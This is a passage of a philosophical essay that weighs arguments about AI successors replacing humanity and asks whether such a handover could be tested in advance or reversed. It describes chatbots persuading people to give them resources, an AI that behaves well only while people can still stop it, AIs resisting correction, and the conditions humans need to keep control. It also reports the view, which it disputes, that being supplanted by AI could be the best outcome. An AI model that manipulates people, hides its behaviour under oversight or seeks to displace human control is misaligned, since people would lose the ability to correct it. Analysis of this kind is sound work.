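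One of their variants suits the expansion criterion especially well. Suppose the AI that is rearranging the nearby stars discovers a better idea of value as it spreads outwards. It could go back and replace what it made earlier, which would raise the question of replacement again for its own creations. Or it could leave the earlier region alone and apply the new idea only further out. Repeating this would surround Earth with rings, each preserving the idea of value the AI held when it made that ring. Earlier kinds of mind would survive as new ones appeared, at least until the AI ran out of space.

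The drawback of the basic version is that life from Earth can't spread beyond its region. Baum and Owe don't think preservation requires everything to stay the same, but people confined to one region forever would have fewer possible futures than they have now. They would also depend on a far more powerful neighbour to keep its promise.

The biologist Michael Levin would rather different kinds of beings mix than live apart. In a Noema essay on possible minds, he uses the word *synthbiosis* for mutually beneficial relationships between radically different beings. He expects people with engineered senses, robots containing human cells and stranger beings to live together, and thinks this is possible because all agents pursue goals, can be harmed and see the world from a limited perspective. He considers the rule "only love your own kind" a worse mistake than loving objects that only seem to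 have minds.

Yet Levin doesn't insist on coexistence. He tells readers to stop worrying about being edged out and to ask "who we want to be edged out by". If creative and compassionate agents with meaningful lives supplanted humanity, he says, that would be the best long-term outcome he could hope for. He compares this to parents wanting their children to surpass them. But parents die whether or not they have children, and their children's success doesn't stop other families from continuing. Supplanting humanity would eventually end every human family, including those that wanted to continue.

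Joe Carlsmith, who has written widely on AI and ethics, uses "successor" differently. According to the notes to *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, a November 2025 episode of Faggella's podcast, Carlsmith sees the successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, not a single entity, with AIs as tools that help people think more clearly and become better philosophers. If humans still made the decisions, nothing would have succeeded them in the sense used here, although their civilisation might change beyond recognition. This future could meet the expansion criterion if wiser people chose to keep exploring. But if people came to accept whatever the AIs recommended, the AIs would be deciding how the future goes, and humans could lose that role without agreeing to give it up.

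### Preferring one's own kind

All these proposals start by asking what would be best overall. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery objects to being told that she must care most about the answer. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is reasonable to prefer one's own family to strangers with similar qualities.
2. Nobody would kill or sterilise their family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and nobody should have to.
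3. People can care about humanity in a similar way, as their own kind.
4. So they may refuse to let AIs replace humanity, even if the AIs would be better by an impartial standard.

She grants that a theory of value on which only biological humans matter would be hard to justify, so pointing out that AIs could be conscious doesn't answer her. She also accepts gradual change in which each generation approves of the next, which is roughly how humans descended from other apes. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

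The obvious weakness of partiality is that people have also used loyalty to their own kind to excuse racism. One critic remarks that he has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Having an instinct doesn't justify acting on it. But defending your home is different from taking someone else's. Panickssery's third step, from family to species, is harder to defend. A mother's love for her children doesn't extend to everyone who will be alive in ten thousand years, and some people feel no closer to those distant humans than to distant AIs. The argument works best for people now alive and for the descendants they hope to have.

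It also does not count against the expansion criterion as a claim about what is best. Someone could accept the criterion and still oppose any succession, just as a father can admit that another child sings better than his own without wanting to swap them. AIs with a similar loyalty to their own kind could make the same argument against us.

Sigal Samuel's objection in Vox, that all value is value to someone, goes further. If she is right, nobody can defend replacement as better for the universe, because the universe isn't someone. This is a good reply to people who appeal to cosmic evolution, but it is less effective against someone who says the successor would be better for the trillions of new minds it would create, since each of them would also be someone. To answer that, Samuel would need to add, as Korsgaard does, that beings who never exist miss nothing.

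The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a different case in a Vox interview with Samuel, reposted as *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026). She agrees that humans were wrong to treat other animals as mere tools, but she thinks the mistake was forgetting that we depend on other living things, and that correcting it gives us no reason to think humans are unimportant. She would set aside philosophy that adopts "the universal point of view" and ignores urgent needs, partly because rulers have often used utopias to distract people from how they live now. She says survival is a positive future for a species under threat.

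A defender of the expansion criterion can reply that people are already trying to build successors, so putting off thinking about them is risky too. Vallor's better argument draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea of *autofabrication*, or self-making, which holds that humans have no fixed blueprint and must keep deciding how to live. If that is right, humanity, like a creative machine, can keep developing. Humans have been adding to the range of values all along, and Vallor expects them to do more of it once they are free from fear and want. She would also welcome a future in which humans share the planet with many more kinds of mind, but she resents companies selling products that, in her view, only imitate minds.

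### Does it matter why people believe in succession?

Vallor describes contempt for humanity as a symptom of lonely and uncertain times. Kulveit's essay explains in more detail why such ideas might spread. People who build advanced AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Ideas that ease this uncomfortable tension spread more easily. Belief in a worthy successor eases it very well, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as progress. Other people may find this belief easier to live with than the thought of becoming obsolete.

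The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't refute the belief. Someone might trust a bridge mainly because he has to cross it every day and can't bear to worry, and the bridge might still be sound. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, and he separately lists his reasons for thinking it false. A commenter objected that it is bad form to offer psychological explanations for opponents' beliefs before answering them, and that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety.

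The explanation does weaken the evidence from popularity. If belief in succession would spread through AI companies whether or not it were true, a crowded symposium is little evidence that it is true. Kulveit adds that AI systems now pass such ideas on. In settings without much oversight, the chatbot personas that last may be those that claim to be conscious and win people's sympathy.

### Could anyone check beforehand?

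A candidate successor's own account would be the easiest evidence to collect, but a system that could talk us into a handover might do so whether or not it met the criterion. Kulveit notes that chatbots have already persuaded some people to give them resources and campaign for their rights, without making any great advance in moral philosophy.

Watching what it does would be better, but the criterion requires a successor to *keep* widening the range, and nobody can watch for ever. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating how likely an unbroken run is to continue when we know only its length so far. After *n* successes, the chance of *m* more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If an AI had widened the range every year for a century, the rule would give it about an even chance of doing so for another century, and about 1 chance in 10,000 of continuing for a million years.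 Knowing how the AI worked could greatly improve these odds, but if Goertzel is right, it would help least with the most open-ended minds.

A trial could rule out some bad successors, such as an AI that resisted correction, harmed the minds in its care or kept returning to one fixed aim. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because any trial we could safely run would give the AI limited power, and it would have reason to behave well while people could still stop it. The happiness successor would also invent a lot while building its first galaxies, so even an honest version might pass.

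### Could people undo a handover?

If people could take back control, checking beforehand would matter less. The framework that Chin and colleagues use for control gives a way to work out what this would require. They identify four things that anyone in control needs:

- **Goals they can re-set.** Humans would have to exist and be able to agree on what they wanted instead. Extinction removes this permanently, but permanent quarrelling could be almost as bad.
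- **A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.** Humans would have to notice that something was wrong, perhaps through instruments the successor built.
- **Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.** Here the successor itself would be in the way, with far more power than they had.
- **Subsystems whose goals fit theirs.** The machines running the farms, hospitals and power stations would have to obey humans rather than the successor.

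Each requirement gets harder to meet over time. People who haven't run a power grid for three generations can't take one over in a week, even if they want to.

Chin and colleagues also point out that control comes in levels, so someone can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. This suggests handing over parts of life, such as traffic or drug research, while people keep the power to decide which parts. Such arrangements could be reversible and would be a sensible way to learn. But an AI that humans can dismiss whenever they like doesn't yet decide how the future goes, so it hasn't succeeded them.

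A full successor could still choose to step down, but that would depend on its character, which nobody could check in advance. The Roman general Sulla gave up his dictatorship voluntarily, at a time when no one in Rome could have forced him to.
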